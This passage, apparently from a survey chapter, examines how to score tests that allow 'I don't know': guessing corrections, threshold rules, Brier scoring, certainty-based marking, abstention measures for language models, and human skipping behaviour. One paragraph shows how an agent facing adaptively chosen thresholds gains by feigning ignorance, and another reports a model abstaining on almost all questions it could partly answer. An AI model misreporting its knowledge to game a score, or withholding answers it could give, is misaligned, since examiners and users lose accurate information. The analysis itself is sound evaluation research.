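The corrected score is also meant to estimate how many answers the pupil knew, but this estimate depends on the doubtful assumption of blind guessing, which de Finetti also rejected. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption "usually totally implausible", but also described a different assumption under which corrected scores are clearly better than simple counts of correct answers. An earlier review, *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, listed partial knowledge and unequal willingness to gamble among the things that undermine the model. Massengill and Shuford showed that the formula recovers the number of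 known answers only if every guess is blind, the pupil has no false beliefs and luck is exactly average.

Consider three pupils who each get 60 right and 40 wrong on a test of 100 questions with five options.

- The first knew 50 answers and guessed blindly on the other 50, with average luck.
- The second knew 20 and narrowed the other 80 down to two options each.
- The third knew 60 and firmly believed 40 falsehoods.

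All three get a corrected score of 60 − 40/4 = 50, which is right only for the first. Shuford and Massengill (1966), in *The Effect of Guessing on the Quality of Personnel and Counseling Decisions*, prove that if a pupil knows a share a of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate g, the scores follow the same distribution as for a pupil who knows a share a + g(1 − a) and never guesses right. That formula gives 0.6 for all three pupils. More scores from a test on which everyone answers every question would therefore not distinguish them, so the examiner needs either outside information about g or a format that makes pupils report their doubts.

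### Yes, no or "I don't know"

On an open question, the agent's credence in its best answer can be anywhere between 0 and 1. On a yes-or-no question it is never below one half, because an agent that finds "yes" unlikely can say "no". Let c be the agent's credence that the statement is true. For a threshold t of at least 0.5, its best reply is then

- yes, if c is above t;
- no, if c is below 1 − t;
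- "I don't know", if c is in between.

With L = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and the middle range shrinks to the single point c = 0.5. All three replies have an expected score of 0 at that point, so abstaining is never strictly the best reply. With L below 1, abstaining is always worse than giving the more likely answer. This is why the classical correction, which for two options is right minus wrong, gives a student no reason to leave a true-or-false question blank. An examiner who wants unsure students to say "I don't know" on such questions has to set L above 1.

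The best response differs across the three test cases. A reader who is sure that 7 is prime should say so at any of these thresholds. A reader with a credence of 40% that 8,051 is prime should say "no" when L = 1, for an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. When L = 3, "no" has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the reader should abstain. The question about the stranger's birthday is open-ended, and a guess has one chance in 365 of being right, so the reader should abstain even when L = 1. Guessing would have a positive expected score only if the penalty for a wrong date were less than 1/364 of a point.

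A penalty of L = 1 makes an agent withhold every answer it finds less likely than not to be correct on an open test, but it never makes the agent withhold an answer on a yes-or-no test. It would therefore be a mistake to compare abstention rates between the two kinds of test at the same L.

### What a reply reveals

An examiner can infer from a three-way answer which of three intervals the agent's credence lies in, provided the agent is following the rule. With L = 3, "yes" means above 75%, "no" means below 25%, and "I don't know" means anything from 25% to 75%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes the same point about Chow's rule. If the threshold is 80%, the decision is the same whether the probability is above 88% or above 96%. An engineer can treat this as an advantage because the machine never needs to work out exact probabilities, but an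 examiner loses information about the agent's credence.

Asking the same question at several thresholds gives a narrower range for the agent's credence. Suppose an agent says "yes" at t = 0.5 and at t = 0.75 but abstains at t = 0.9. Its credence is then between 75% and 90%. The three thresholds divide the scale into six intervals, with boundaries at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%.

Asking the same question at different thresholds also tests whether an agent is consistent. As Moon points out, an agent with fixed beliefs that declines a question at one threshold cannot sensibly answer it at a higher one. An agent that does so either has changed its credence or is not applying the threshold to it. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the agent applies the threshold correctly, since an agent that always abstains also passes.

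An examiner who chooses each threshold based on the last reply, halving the interval every time, needs only seven questions to find an honest agent's credence to within 1%. But if every reply is scored, this method gives the agent a reason to lie. Suppose an agent with a credence of 80% has said "yes" at t = 0.5 and now faces t = 0.75. An honest "yes" has an expected score of 0.2 and leads to a question at t = 0.875, where the agent abstains. If it pretends not to know, it scores 0 now but gets an easier question at t = 0.625, where "yes" has an expected score of 0.47. The examiner can prevent this by fixing all the thresholds in advance or by drawing them at random, independently of the replies.

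### From thresholds to the Brier score

Asking at every threshold would reveal the credence exactly, and the total score would then be one we have already met. Use the scale 1 − t, 0, −t, and let y be 1 if the agent's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An agent that acts as if its confidence were r gives the answer at every threshold below r, earning y − t each time, and abstains at every threshold above r. Its scores over all thresholds add up to

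∫₀ʳ (y − t) dt = yr − r²/2 = y/2 − (r − y)²/2.

The last step uses y² = y, which holds for 0 and 1. The second term is minus half the Brier penalty. The first term depends on whether the answer was right but not on the confidence the agent reported. So the total is half the quadratic score plus a term that the report cannot affect.

For a yes-or-no question, let r be the reported credence in the statement, and let y be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Averaging the score for three-way answers over all thresholds from 0.5 to 1 gives exactly ¼ − (r − y)², which is how much lower the agent's Brier penalty is than that of a constant 50% report.

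The same holds for proper rules in general, with different weights. In the drawing with the convex curve G, a single threshold is a line that stays flat up to t and then rises with slope 1. Adding many such bent lines produces a smooth curve, and the weight on each threshold is the curvature of G at that point. In *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) state that every proper score for a true-or-false statement, written as a penalty, is a weighted mixture of elementary threshold scores, and that the Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 2. They trace this representation to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and to Mark Schervish in 1989.

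Ehm and colleagues also connect each threshold t to a practical choice, where t is the ratio of a cost to a loss. A farmer who can spend 30 to save a crop worth 100 from frost should do so if the chance of frost is above 30%. The Brier score in effect gives equal weight to users with every possible ratio. The logarithmic rule, with its curvature of 1/(t(1 − t)), gives far more weight to users who need near-certainty.

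This explains why the two rules disagreed about the agent with ten statements, which did better than a constant forecast of 50% until it reported 99% instead of 90% for four of them. Three of those four were true. At thresholds between 0.75 and 0.9, the agent was already losing points by accepting all four, since only 75% of them were true. Reporting 99% makes it also accept them at thresholds between 0.9 and 0.99. The Brier rule gives this narrow band a weight of 2, which adds 0.14 to the total penalty. Under the logarithmic rule, the weight in the band ranges from 11 to 101, and the added penalty of 2.02 is enough to put the agent behind the constant forecast.

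Ehm and colleagues show that a forecaster who does at least as well as another at every threshold also does at least as well under every proper rule. Comparing two forecasters at every threshold can therefore show which is better without choosing a rule. The agent in the example does not have this advantage over a constant report of 50%, even with its original reports. It does better at thresholds between 0.25 and 0.75 but worse between 0.2 and 0.25 and between 0.75 and 0.9.

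### Between one threshold and a full probability

Certainty-based marking uses a few thresholds at once. In the scheme that Gardner-Medwin describes in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*, students at University College London gave an answer and a confidence level of 1, 2 or 3. A right answer earned 1, 2 or 3 marks accordingly, and a wrong answer earned 0, −2 or −6. For a student whose answer has a probability p of being right, the expected marks are

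- p at level 1;
- 4p − 2 at level 2;
- 9p − 6 at level 3.

The scheme can be seen as a stack of separate bets. Level 1 is an answer with no error penalty. Moving up to level 2 adds 1 mark if the answer is right and takes away 2 if it is wrong. That is an error penalty of 2, so level 2 overtakes level 1 at p = 2/3. Moving up to level 3 adds 1 or takes away 4. That is a penalty of 4, so level 3 overtakes level 2 at p = 0.8.

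Gardner-Medwin notes that on true-or-false questions the six possible marks lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. The scheme is therefore roughly a logarithmic rule with a limit on losses. In its first trial, medical students revising for exams saw 6,950 questions from a bank of 376 true-or-false items. They were right on 56% of their answers at level 1, 71% at level 2 and 83% at level 3. Each figure is in the range where that level is the best choice (50–67%, 67–80% and above 80%). But these are averages over volunteers, and in four of the 107 sessions the students were clearly overconfident at level 3. Gardner-Medwin reports in *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* that the college later used the scheme in 17 medical exams with more than 300 students each.

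The teaching platform Moodle now offers the same marks. Its guide, *Using certainty-based marking*, defines the levels by probabilities instead of words like "sure". It also lists a "no idea" reply worth 0. A student who wants marks should always guess at level 1 instead, since a wrong guess there also scores 0.

Massengill and Shuford analysed an older, related format that the educational researcher Robert Ebel described in 1965. Students marked each statement as probably true, possibly true, possibly false or probably false, or they skipped it. In one version, the best reply changes from "possibly" to "probably" at a credence of two thirds, and skipping is never better than a tie for best, which happens only at exactly 50%. For a true-or-false statement, the formats compare as follows.

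| Format | Credences at which the best reply changes |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary exam | 50% |
| Three-way answer, L = 3 | 25%, 75% |
| Ebel's "probably" and "possibly" | 33%, 50%, 67% |
| Certainty-based marking | 20%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% |
| Stated probability with the Brier rule | all |

With more than two options, a student can have partial knowledge that no confidence level for a single answer captures. The psychologist Clyde Coombs and two colleagues, Milholland and Womer, therefore had students cross out the options they believed to be wrong. On a scale equivalent to the one Massengill and Shuford use, a student gains 1 point for each wrong option crossed out and loses k − 1 points for crossing out the right one. Crossing out an option with credence c then has an expected gain of

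(1 − c) − (k − 1)c = 1 − kc,

which is positive when c is below 1/k. Each option is in effect a separate question with its own choice to abstain, and the error penalty is k − 1.

The student who gave "puppy" 60% and "duck" 40% as the meaning of "whelp" should cross out the other three words. That earns 3 of the 4 possible points and shows the examiner exactly which options the student could exclude. But it hides the student's preference for "puppy". A student with the two percentages reversed, or one evenly torn between the two words, would hand in the same paper. Massengill and Shuford found that stated probabilities could identify such a tie between some of the options, but none of the formats with a fixed list of replies could.

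## Estimating knowledge from right, wrong and withheld answers

After marking a test of N questions, an examiner has three counts: R right answers, W wrong answers and U withheld ones. Suppose three agents take the same 100 questions. Agent A answers everything and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Agent B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and withholds 40. Agent C replies "I don't know" every time.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
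| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | R/N | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| Coverage | (R + W)/N | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | R/(R + W) | 60% | 83% | undefined |
| Wrong answers among all questions not answered correctly | W/(W + U) | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Net score, L = 1 | R − W | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Net score, L = 3 | R − 3W | −60 | 20 | 0 |
| Net score, L = 9 | R − 9W | −300 | −40 | 0 |

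A has the best accuracy, B has the best net score at L = 1 and L = 3, and C has the best at L = 9. B overtakes A once the error penalty exceeds 1/3, and C overtakes B once it exceeds 5. C's win is relevant to real evaluations. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, scored 36 language models with L = 1 and noted that a model abstaining from every question would have come fourth.

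Papers often use the same name for different measures. Jackson and colleagues call W/(W + U) the "hallucination rate" (they also count partially correct answers in the denominator), while *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses that name for W/N. B's rate is 20% by the first definition and 10% by the second. In the psychology of memory, *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) calls R/N "quantity" and R/(R + W) "accuracy". A witness who names three of the five people present, and nobody else, has a quantity of 60% and an accuracy of 100%. Naming a fourth person who was not there lowers accuracy to 75% but leaves quantity at 60%. If the witness has to answer every question, the two measures are equal.

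The rate W/(W + U) describes what an agent does when it fails to give the right answer, not how often it fails, so it only makes sense alongside the accuracy. An agent with 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones has a rate of 100%, just like A.

### What a single score mixes together

An abstention is neither right nor wrong, but a single score has to assign it a value. As Zhang and colleagues point out, accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, W/N counts it as a right one, and R − W puts it halfway between. Two agents can therefore get different scores just because one answers more often. If A withheld 40 of its answers at random, it would on average keep 36 right answers and 24 wrong ones. Its net score at L = 3 would rise from −60 to −36 without any judgment about which answers to withhold.

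B's three counts also don't determine how much B knows, because they would be the same however many of its withheld answers were right. Suppose B had a best guess for each of the 40 questions it didn't answer. If 10 of those guesses were right, B would have got 60 right by answering everything, exactly like A, so the two would differ only in their readiness to answer. If 25 were right, B would have got 75 and would know a good deal more than A.

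### Asking for an answer anyway

The simplest remedy is to ask B for those guesses. In the procedure that Goldsmith (2011), in *Quantity-Accuracy Profiles or Type-2 Signal Detection Measures?*, describes, the agent has to give its best answer to every question, along with the probability that it is right. The agent also decides which answers to put forward for points, and typically loses points for wrong ones. The examiner can then estimate several things separately:

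- what the agent can retrieve, from the share of all its best answers that are right;
- how well it judges those answers, from the calibration of its stated probabilities and from how well they separate right answers from wrong ones;
- its threshold, from the stated probability above which it puts answers forward;
- how closely its decisions to answer follow its own stated confidence.

Language models can take such a test in a single reply. *I-CALM* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to add its best possible guess when it says "I don't know."

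The examiner then compares the forced answers with blind guessing. If the questions have four options and B gets 10 of its 40 forced answers right, that is the number expected from luck. B would need at least 16 to rule out luck at the usual 5% level. This comparison can easily miss partial knowledge. An agent that could eliminate one option on every question would expect about 13 right answers, and would reach 16 only about a quarter of the time. On an open question, a blind guess hardly ever succeeds, so even a few right answers are evidence of knowledge. For example, an agent that guessed the birthdays of 40 strangers would get two or more right by luck in only about one of every 180 such tests.

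Requiring a model to answer can reveal knowledge that it doesn't show when it may abstain. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave language models four-option questions about financial news, with and without the reply "I don't know". When one model could abstain, it was right on 98.4% of the questions it answered but on only 3.5% of all questions, so it must have answered fewer than 4% of them. When it had to answer, it was right on 53.8%. If its answers to the questions it had answered before stayed the same, it was right on about 52% of the others, twice the rate of a blind guess. An examiner who had only the first test's counts of right, wrong and withheld answers would have thought that the model knew almost nothing.

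The method also slightly separates two of the test cases. A reader who stops after the quick checks would answer "no" to "Is 8,051 prime?", and over many such numbers would be right about 60% of the time. A reader forced to guess whether strangers were born in the first half of the year would be right about half the time. The examiner has to ask for the guess about primes at once, since a reader with a few more minutes might start testing divisors.

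### Accuracy at every level of coverage

If the agent also states its confidence, the examiner can work out how it would have done at other thresholds. The examiner ranks the agent's answers by confidence, withholds the least confident ones first, and plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against coverage. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) plots the error rate instead and credits this "risk-coverage curve" to a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener.

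A's curve ends at 60% accuracy at full coverage. If A's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, the curve would be flat at 60%. If every right answer ranked above every wrong one, accuracy would stay at 100% until coverage reached 60%, then fall. If 50 of A's 60 most confident answers are right, its curve passes through B's result, and A could have matched B by withholding the other 40 answers.

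Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing agents at the same coverage. In their example, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second model might also reach 99% on its most confident 5%, but checking this requires its accuracy at different levels of coverage. Examiners can also set a maximum error rate and compare how many questions each agent can answer without exceeding it. Results at very low coverage are unreliable, and *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting error rates based on fewer than 50 answers.

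Many papers summarize the whole curve by the area under the error rate, where lower is better. This area again mixes knowledge with self-knowledge. For an agent with accuracy a, it is 1 − a if the agent's confidence is uninformative and 1 − a + a ln a if its confidence ranks its answers perfectly. An agent that is right 60% of the time and ranks its answers perfectly gets 0.09, which is slightly better than the 0.10 for an agent that is right 90% of the time but has uninformative confidence.

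At a fixed coverage, Zhang and colleagues split the error rate exactly. Let e be the error rate when an agent answers everything and v its coverage after some change, such as training it to abstain. Let g be the net number of wrong answers that the change corrects, as a share of the answered questions, and let d be the share of the withheld questions that the agent originally got wrong. The new error rate is

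e/v − g − d(1 − v)/v.

If A became B by withholding 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones, then e = 0.4, v = 0.6, g = 0 and d = 0.75. The formula gives 0.67 − 0.5 = 0.17, or 10 errors in 60 answers. Zhang and colleagues used it to compare language models before and after training to abstain, with a separate filter to withhold doubtful answers. With the best filter, d was about 84% both before and after training. The trained models made fewer errors because their answers were more accurate, not because they were better at choosing what to withhold.

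### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory makes a similar separation without a full curve. It assumes that each statement gives the agent some evidence that it is true. True statements give more on average, but the amounts vary, so the bell-shaped distributions for true and false statements overlap. The agent says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a level called its criterion. Its sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centers of the two distributions, in standard deviations.

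Let H be the share of true statements that the agent accepts and F the share of false ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If both distributions have the same width, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A positive c means the agent is reluctant to say "yes". Suppose one agent accepts 84% of the true statements and 16% of the false ones, and a more cautious agent accepts 50% and 2%. On a test with equal numbers of true and false statements, their accuracies are 84% and 74%, but d′ is about 2 for both, so they distinguish true from false equally well. They differ only in c, which is 0 for the first agent and about 1 for the second.

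Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found a real pair of this kind. On a test of when to call a software tool, two language models had almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool and the other called it in most cases. Dong and colleagues warn that c depends on a test's mix of examples, so it cannot be compared between tests, and that it also includes any bias towards a particular word. To detect this bias, they reversed some questions so that "no" meant acting. Four of the 16 models they checked this way were cautious mainly because of a bias towards saying "no".

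The theory applies to abstention if we treat the agent's right answers as the signal. H is then the share of its right answers that it gives rather than withholds, and F is the same share for its wrong answers. If 10 of B's 40 withheld guesses were right, H is 50/60 and F is 10/40, which gives d′ = 1.64 and c = −0.15. B judges its own answers fairly well and leans slightly towards answering. The formulas give no result for A or C, because an agent that always answers or always abstains never shows whether it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

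In *No Special K!* (2007), Higham applied this version of the theory to questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. The results did not fit the assumption behind the correction for guessing, that people either know an answer or guess blindly. A model with two overlapping bell curves of equal width fitted them better.

Goldsmith objects that the theory can lead an examiner to mistake overconfidence for boldness. Suppose a misleading lecture makes students more confident in all their answers, and they still give any answer they think is at least 70% likely to be right. They will answer more questions, and c will fall as if they had become more willing to risk errors. If the students also stated how likely each answer was to be right, the examiner could see that only their confidence had changed. But the students may also have begun to use higher numbers for the same feeling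 of confidence, and then the stated probabilities would mislead the examiner.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) measures, without assuming bell curves, how much an agent's confidence reduces the examiner's uncertainty about whether its answer is right. If the examiner knows only that 60 of B's best answers are right and 40 are wrong, the uncertainty is 0.97 bits per question. Knowing which answers B withheld lowers it to 0.71 bits, a reduction of about 26%. This measure also works for open questions, where some of the standard signal detection measures are undefined. On one of the two question sets, the most accurate of the four language models tested had the least informative confidence.

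### Uninformed and misinformed agents

An agent is uninformed if it has no belief about the answer and misinformed if it has a false one. In the earlier example with twenty yes-or-no questions, Anna knew ten answers and had no idea about the rest, while Carla was certain of all twenty but wrong about five. Suppose Anna now leaves blank the ten questions whose answers she doesn't know.

| Measure | Anna | Carla |
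| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 50% | 75% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 100% | 75% |
| W/(W + U) | 0% | 100% |
| Net score, L = 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Net score, L = 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Total Brier penalty | 2.5 | 5 |

Carla has the higher accuracy, and the net score at L = 1 does not distinguish the two students. The other measures show the difference, but all of them except the Brier penalty depend on Anna being willing to leave questions blank. If she guesses, her wrong answers look just like Carla's. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because Anna reports 50% for each question she doesn't know.

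Political scientists face this difficulty when they survey people to measure how many hold false beliefs. A 2021 dissertation, *Misinformed?*, argues that earlier work exaggerated the number because its methods could not distinguish false beliefs held with certainty from wrong guesses. *Misinformed About the Affordable Care Act?* counted only wrong answers that people were confident in, and found that these were far less common than wrong answers in general. Even a confident wrong answer may not reflect a firm belief. *Measuring Misperceptions?* (Graham 2023) found that people who said they were 100% certain of a falsehood often gave a different answer when asked again later. Repeating the question is therefore a useful check, since a firm false belief should produce the same wrong answer twice.

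Forcing agents to answer helps distinguish ignorance from false belief only on some tests. On yes-or-no questions, uninformed agents guess correctly about half the time, so a score well below half suggests false beliefs. On open questions, uninformed and misinformed agents are both nearly always wrong.

### How many questions are enough

With 100 questions, luck would typically move B's net score by about 7 points at L = 1, 12 at L = 3 and 29 at L = 9. B's score of 40 at L = 1 is clearly better than C's 0, but its score of 20 at L = 3 is weaker evidence. With a large penalty, a few errors largely determine the score. Measuring B's score as precisely at L = 9 as at L = 1 would take about 19 times as many questions.

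Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, build a definition of understanding from such scores. An examiner first fixes the scope, which is a set of questions and the probability of drawing each one. Every possible answer to a question, including "I don't know", gets a score from 0 to 1, and an answer that scores 0 counts as ridiculous. An agent understands the subject if

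1. its average score over the whole scope reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and
2. the probability of a ridiculous answer stays below a very small limit.

The value of an abstention can differ between questions. "I don't know" might be a ridiculous reply to 1 + 1 but the best possible reply to a famous unsolved problem. C could pass only if "I don't know" earned the passing grade on average, which would be odd for a test. Ordinary wrong answers lower the average without counting towards the limit, which applies only to absurd answers.

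An examiner can't ask every question in a large scope, so Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate what a random sample can show with 95% confidence. An agent that averages 0.9 over 100 questions passes if the passing grade is 0.81 or lower and fails if it is above about 0.96. For grades in between, the result is inconclusive. With 10,000 questions, the inconclusive range shrinks to 0.892–0.908.

Ruling out rare absurdities takes more questions than estimating the average. If an agent gives a ridiculous answer with probability r, the chance of seeing none in n questions is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so 1,000 answers without an absurdity show only that r is below about 0.003. For an agent to have a 95% chance of answering 100 questions without an absurdity, r must be no more than about 0.0005, and confirming that takes nearly 6,000 answers with none. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest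 1,000 questions to estimate the average and 10,000 to test for absurdities. If a person assesses each answer for $10, the larger test would cost $100,000.

If the agent explains its answers, the examiner may need fewer questions. Suppose half the questions in the scope are about multiplication and half about literature, and the agent shows a correct procedure for multiplying. The examiner can then ask only about literature, and each of those questions counts for as much as four from the full mix when estimating the average, or about two when looking for absurdities. This assumes that the agent used the procedure it gave and would apply it reliably, which Leyton-Brown and Shoham admit is optimistic.

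Asking more questions does not correct errors in marking. Cacioli had to revise an earlier version of the study after finding that the automatic marker had marked 53% of one model's correct answers as wrong, mostly because they were embedded in longer sentences. With better marking, the model whose confidence had seemed most informative dropped to third of four.

### What it means to know more

Even a perfectly marked test may count the same knowledge several times. In *Knowledge Assesment*, Padmanabhan, Governatori and Su give the example of a student who correctly works out 2 × 378, 14.7 × 100 and 58.7 × 0.94, but not 322 ÷ 7 or 6,442 ÷ 16. The student's mark of 60% doesn't show that they can multiply but not divide. Anyone who can do 58.7 × 0.94 can presumably also do 2 × 378, so the easier question adds little information. An examiner could raise this student's mark by adding more multiplications.

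Philosophers meet the same problem when they ask what it is for one person to know more than another. Counting the propositions each person knows is difficult because someone who knows that Ann came to a party can also know that Ann or Bob came, that Ann or Bob or Cid came, and so on without end. The philosopher Nick Treanor also objects that there is no clear rule for where one belief ends and the next begins.

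Habgood-Coote's *Knowing More (About Questions)* proposes counting knowledge relative to a question. A complete answer settles the question entirely, and a person knows more about the question the more complete answers they can rule out. If the question is who came to the party, and only Ann and Bob might have come, there are four complete answers: both, only Ann, only Bob, or nobody. Knowing that Ann came rules out the last two. It follows that Ann or Bob came, but this rules out nothing more, so it adds nothing to the count. Someone who knows only that Bob came if Ann did can rule out just one answer, that only Ann came.

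Counting the answers ruled out gives more weight to the guests we learn about first. With ten possible guests there are 1,024 complete answers. Learning whether the first guest came rules out 512 of them, learning about the second rules out 256, and learning about the last rules out just one. Habgood-Coote leaves open whether each answer ruled out adds the same amount of knowledge. Counting how many times the possibilities have been halved would give all ten guests equal weight, and would match the mark on an exam with one yes-or-no question per guest.

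Comparing different subjects is harder. Someone who has ruled out three of the four possible answers to one question has settled it, but scores lower on a simple count of eliminated answers than someone who has ruled out 16 of 64 answers to another. Habgood-Coote accepts that any way of making such comparisons will be ad hoc.

The method also fails for arithmetic. In this theory, the complete answers to a question are different ways the world could be. But 8,051 is 83 × 97 in every possible world, so the reader has no possibilities to rule out. By this measure, a reader who has never done the division has nothing left to learn about whether 8,051 is prime. Habgood-Coote acknowledges that questions about numbers are an important problem for this theory.

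## How people and animals use the option not to answer

On an exam that awards one point for a correct answer and deducts a quarter of a point for an error, a student who wants the highest expected score should answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds 20%. Real test-takers are more cautious. In a laboratory version of such an exam, described below, people skipped questions they later said they had a better than even chance of getting right. An examiner who took every blank to mean a credence below 20% would badly underestimate their confidence.

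Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, compared how test-takers should decide whether to answer with how they actually decide. Under the classical correction for guessing, leaving a question blank never raises the expected score. But some test-takers misjudge their chances, and some want something other than the highest expected score. Budescu and Bar-Hillel found it very hard to write adequate instructions for these people. Telling them to answer whenever they have partial knowledge generally helps them, but is still problematic. The paper therefore recommends counting only right answers, so that nobody has a reason to leave a blank and scores depend less on people's motives and on how well they judge their own uncertainty.

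### What people leave blank

In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2012) designed an experiment to separate knowledge from the willingness to answer. At a Harvard laboratory, 406 people answered 20 four-option history questions adapted from practice tests for the SAT subject exams. A right answer earned 1 point and a blank earned 0. A wrong answer lost a quarter of a point in some groups and nothing in the others. The participants then accepted or declined 20 gambles with stated odds and the same stakes as the questions. Finally, they answered all 20 questions again without the option to skip.

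In this last part, Baldiga also asked how likely each answer was to be right, using a method that rewards honesty without showing anyone a scoring formula. The participant names a number r. The computer then draws a "robot" whose accuracy is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If the robot's accuracy is below r, the participant's own answer counts, and otherwise the robot answers. A participant with a credence of p in their answer then has a total chance of a right answer of

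pr + (1 − r²)/2 = (1 + p²)/2 − (r − p)²/2,

which is highest when r = p. Misreporting loses half the squared error, so the incentive is the same as under the Brier rule at half the scale.

Of the 102 people who faced no penalty, all but one answered every question. The 304 who faced the quarter-point penalty left the following numbers of questions blank, on average.

| How the experimenter described the test | Men | Women |
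| --- | --- | --- |
| History questions | 2.00 | 3.68 |
| An SAT test | 1.06 | 2.04 |

With four options, even a blind guess has an expected score of 1/16 of a point, so every blank lowered the expected score. When people had to answer the questions they had skipped, they got 39.1% right, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so skipping a question lowered their expected score by about 0.24 points. Seeing the questions a second time is unlikely to explain the 39.1%, because people in the groups without a penalty did no better on their second attempt.

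More surprisingly, when men and women under each description estimated the chance that their answers to the skipped questions were right, their average estimates were between 54% and 62%. They had skipped these questions even though they were overconfident about their answers.

If everyone either knew an answer or guessed blindly, a success rate of 39.1% would mean that people knew about 19% of the answers they withheld. That model is too simple, as the sections on scoring and estimation explained, but it shows roughly how large the effect is. People left most of the blanks because they didn't know the answer, but they knew something about a sizeable minority of the questions they skipped.

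### Caution in the score

Risk aversion is the obvious explanation for the skipped questions, and Baldiga measured it directly by offering people gambles. Every gamble had at least a 25% chance of winning, which made accepting favourable on average. Yet the riskiest gamble that men accepted had, on average, a 39% chance of winning, and the riskiest that women accepted had a 43% chance. People who refused more gambles also skipped more questions.

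People were more willing to answer a question than to take a gamble with the same odds. About 65% of the men and 80% of the women declined a gamble with a 30% chance of winning, but both groups skipped fewer than half of the questions when they were about 30% sure of the answer. The description of the test also affected how many questions people skipped, although it did not change the payment. Baldiga used each person's gambles and stated probabilities to predict how many questions they would skip. Men who took the plain history test were predicted to skip 1.9 questions and skipped 2.0. Men who took the test described as an "SAT" skipped only 1.1, although the prediction was 2.6. An examiner who measured students' risk aversion with lotteries and corrected their exam scores for it would have adjusted this group's scores incorrectly.

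Women skipped more questions than men who knew as much, and they were no less confident in their answers. According to the version of *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* published in 2014, differences in risk preferences explain less than half of the gap in skipping. On the 20-question test with the option to skip, women scored nearly half a point lower than men who got the same number right when skipping wasn't allowed. That put the women almost five places lower in a ranking of about 150 people.

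In the "SAT" group, women who knew less skipped more questions, as the theory predicts, but men skipped about the same number regardless of how much they knew. Among the less knowledgeable half of this group, women left an average of 3.1 questions blank, and men left 1.1.

Evidence from real exams and competitions mostly points the same way.

- Iriberri and Rey-Biel, in *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, studied about 10,000 maths tests on which errors always scored 0. Omissions scored 0 on half of the questions and earned a point on the other half. Girls omitted significantly more questions than boys when omissions earned a point, and it lowered their scores. The difference was larger among the more able.
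- Atwater and Saygin (2020) found that women skipped significantly more questions than men on the Turkish college admission test, but only in some tracks, the quantitative ones among them.
- Baldiga describes a 1991 study by Ben-Shakhar and Sinai of high school students in Jerusalem. Girls skipped more questions than boys even without a penalty and with explicit instructions to guess when unsure.

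Other studies have had different results. *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* cites one in which male first-year students did better than female students on SAT questions when wrong answers had no penalty, but not when the students also rated their confidence. The direction and size of any gender gap seem to depend on the test format. The more general problem for measuring knowledge is that people with the same knowledge differ in how readily they answer, which Baldiga's experiment shows for both men and women.

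The scoring format can matter even when the threshold for answering stays the same. A penalty of 0.25 points for errors and a reward of 0.2 points for blanks both give a threshold of a 20% chance of being right. *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* shows that students treat two such rules alike only if they are neutral towards risk. Suppose a student feels a lost point twice as strongly as a gained one. The penalty then feels like half a point, and the student answers only above 33%. Wrong answers lose no points under the reward for blanks, so the same student still answers above 20%.

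### The SAT and the case for penalties

For decades, the main SAT, like the subject exams, deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. The College Board dropped the deduction from the main SAT in March 2016, when it introduced a new version with four-option questions. Chile's college entrance exam also made a quarter-point deduction until 2015.

In *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests*, Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali (2004) called penalties for wrong answers an irrational practice that intelligent professionals continue despite a better alternative. In their view, penalties fail to solve the problem of guessing and create new problems.

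Defenders of penalties reply that blind guesses add luck to the score. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* cites studies in which guessing made multiple-choice tests less reliable and penalties made them more reliable. This is weaker evidence for penalties than it sounds, because reliability measures how consistently a test ranks people. If readiness to guess is a stable trait, a test that partly measures it will also rank people consistently.

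A better defence of discouraging doubtful answers compares the luck that blanks remove with the error they introduce. By a rough calculation from Baldiga's figures, a cautious person who leaves four blanks on the 20-question test scores about 1 point less on average than a bold person with the same knowledge who answers everything. If the cautious person had answered those four questions, luck would typically have moved their score by about 1.2 points. On a test five times as long, twenty blanks would put them 4.8 points behind, while luck would typically move their score by only 2.7 points. The disadvantage grows in proportion to the length of the test, but the effect of luck grows only with the square root of the length. Discouraging doubtful answers therefore makes more sense on a short test than on a long one.

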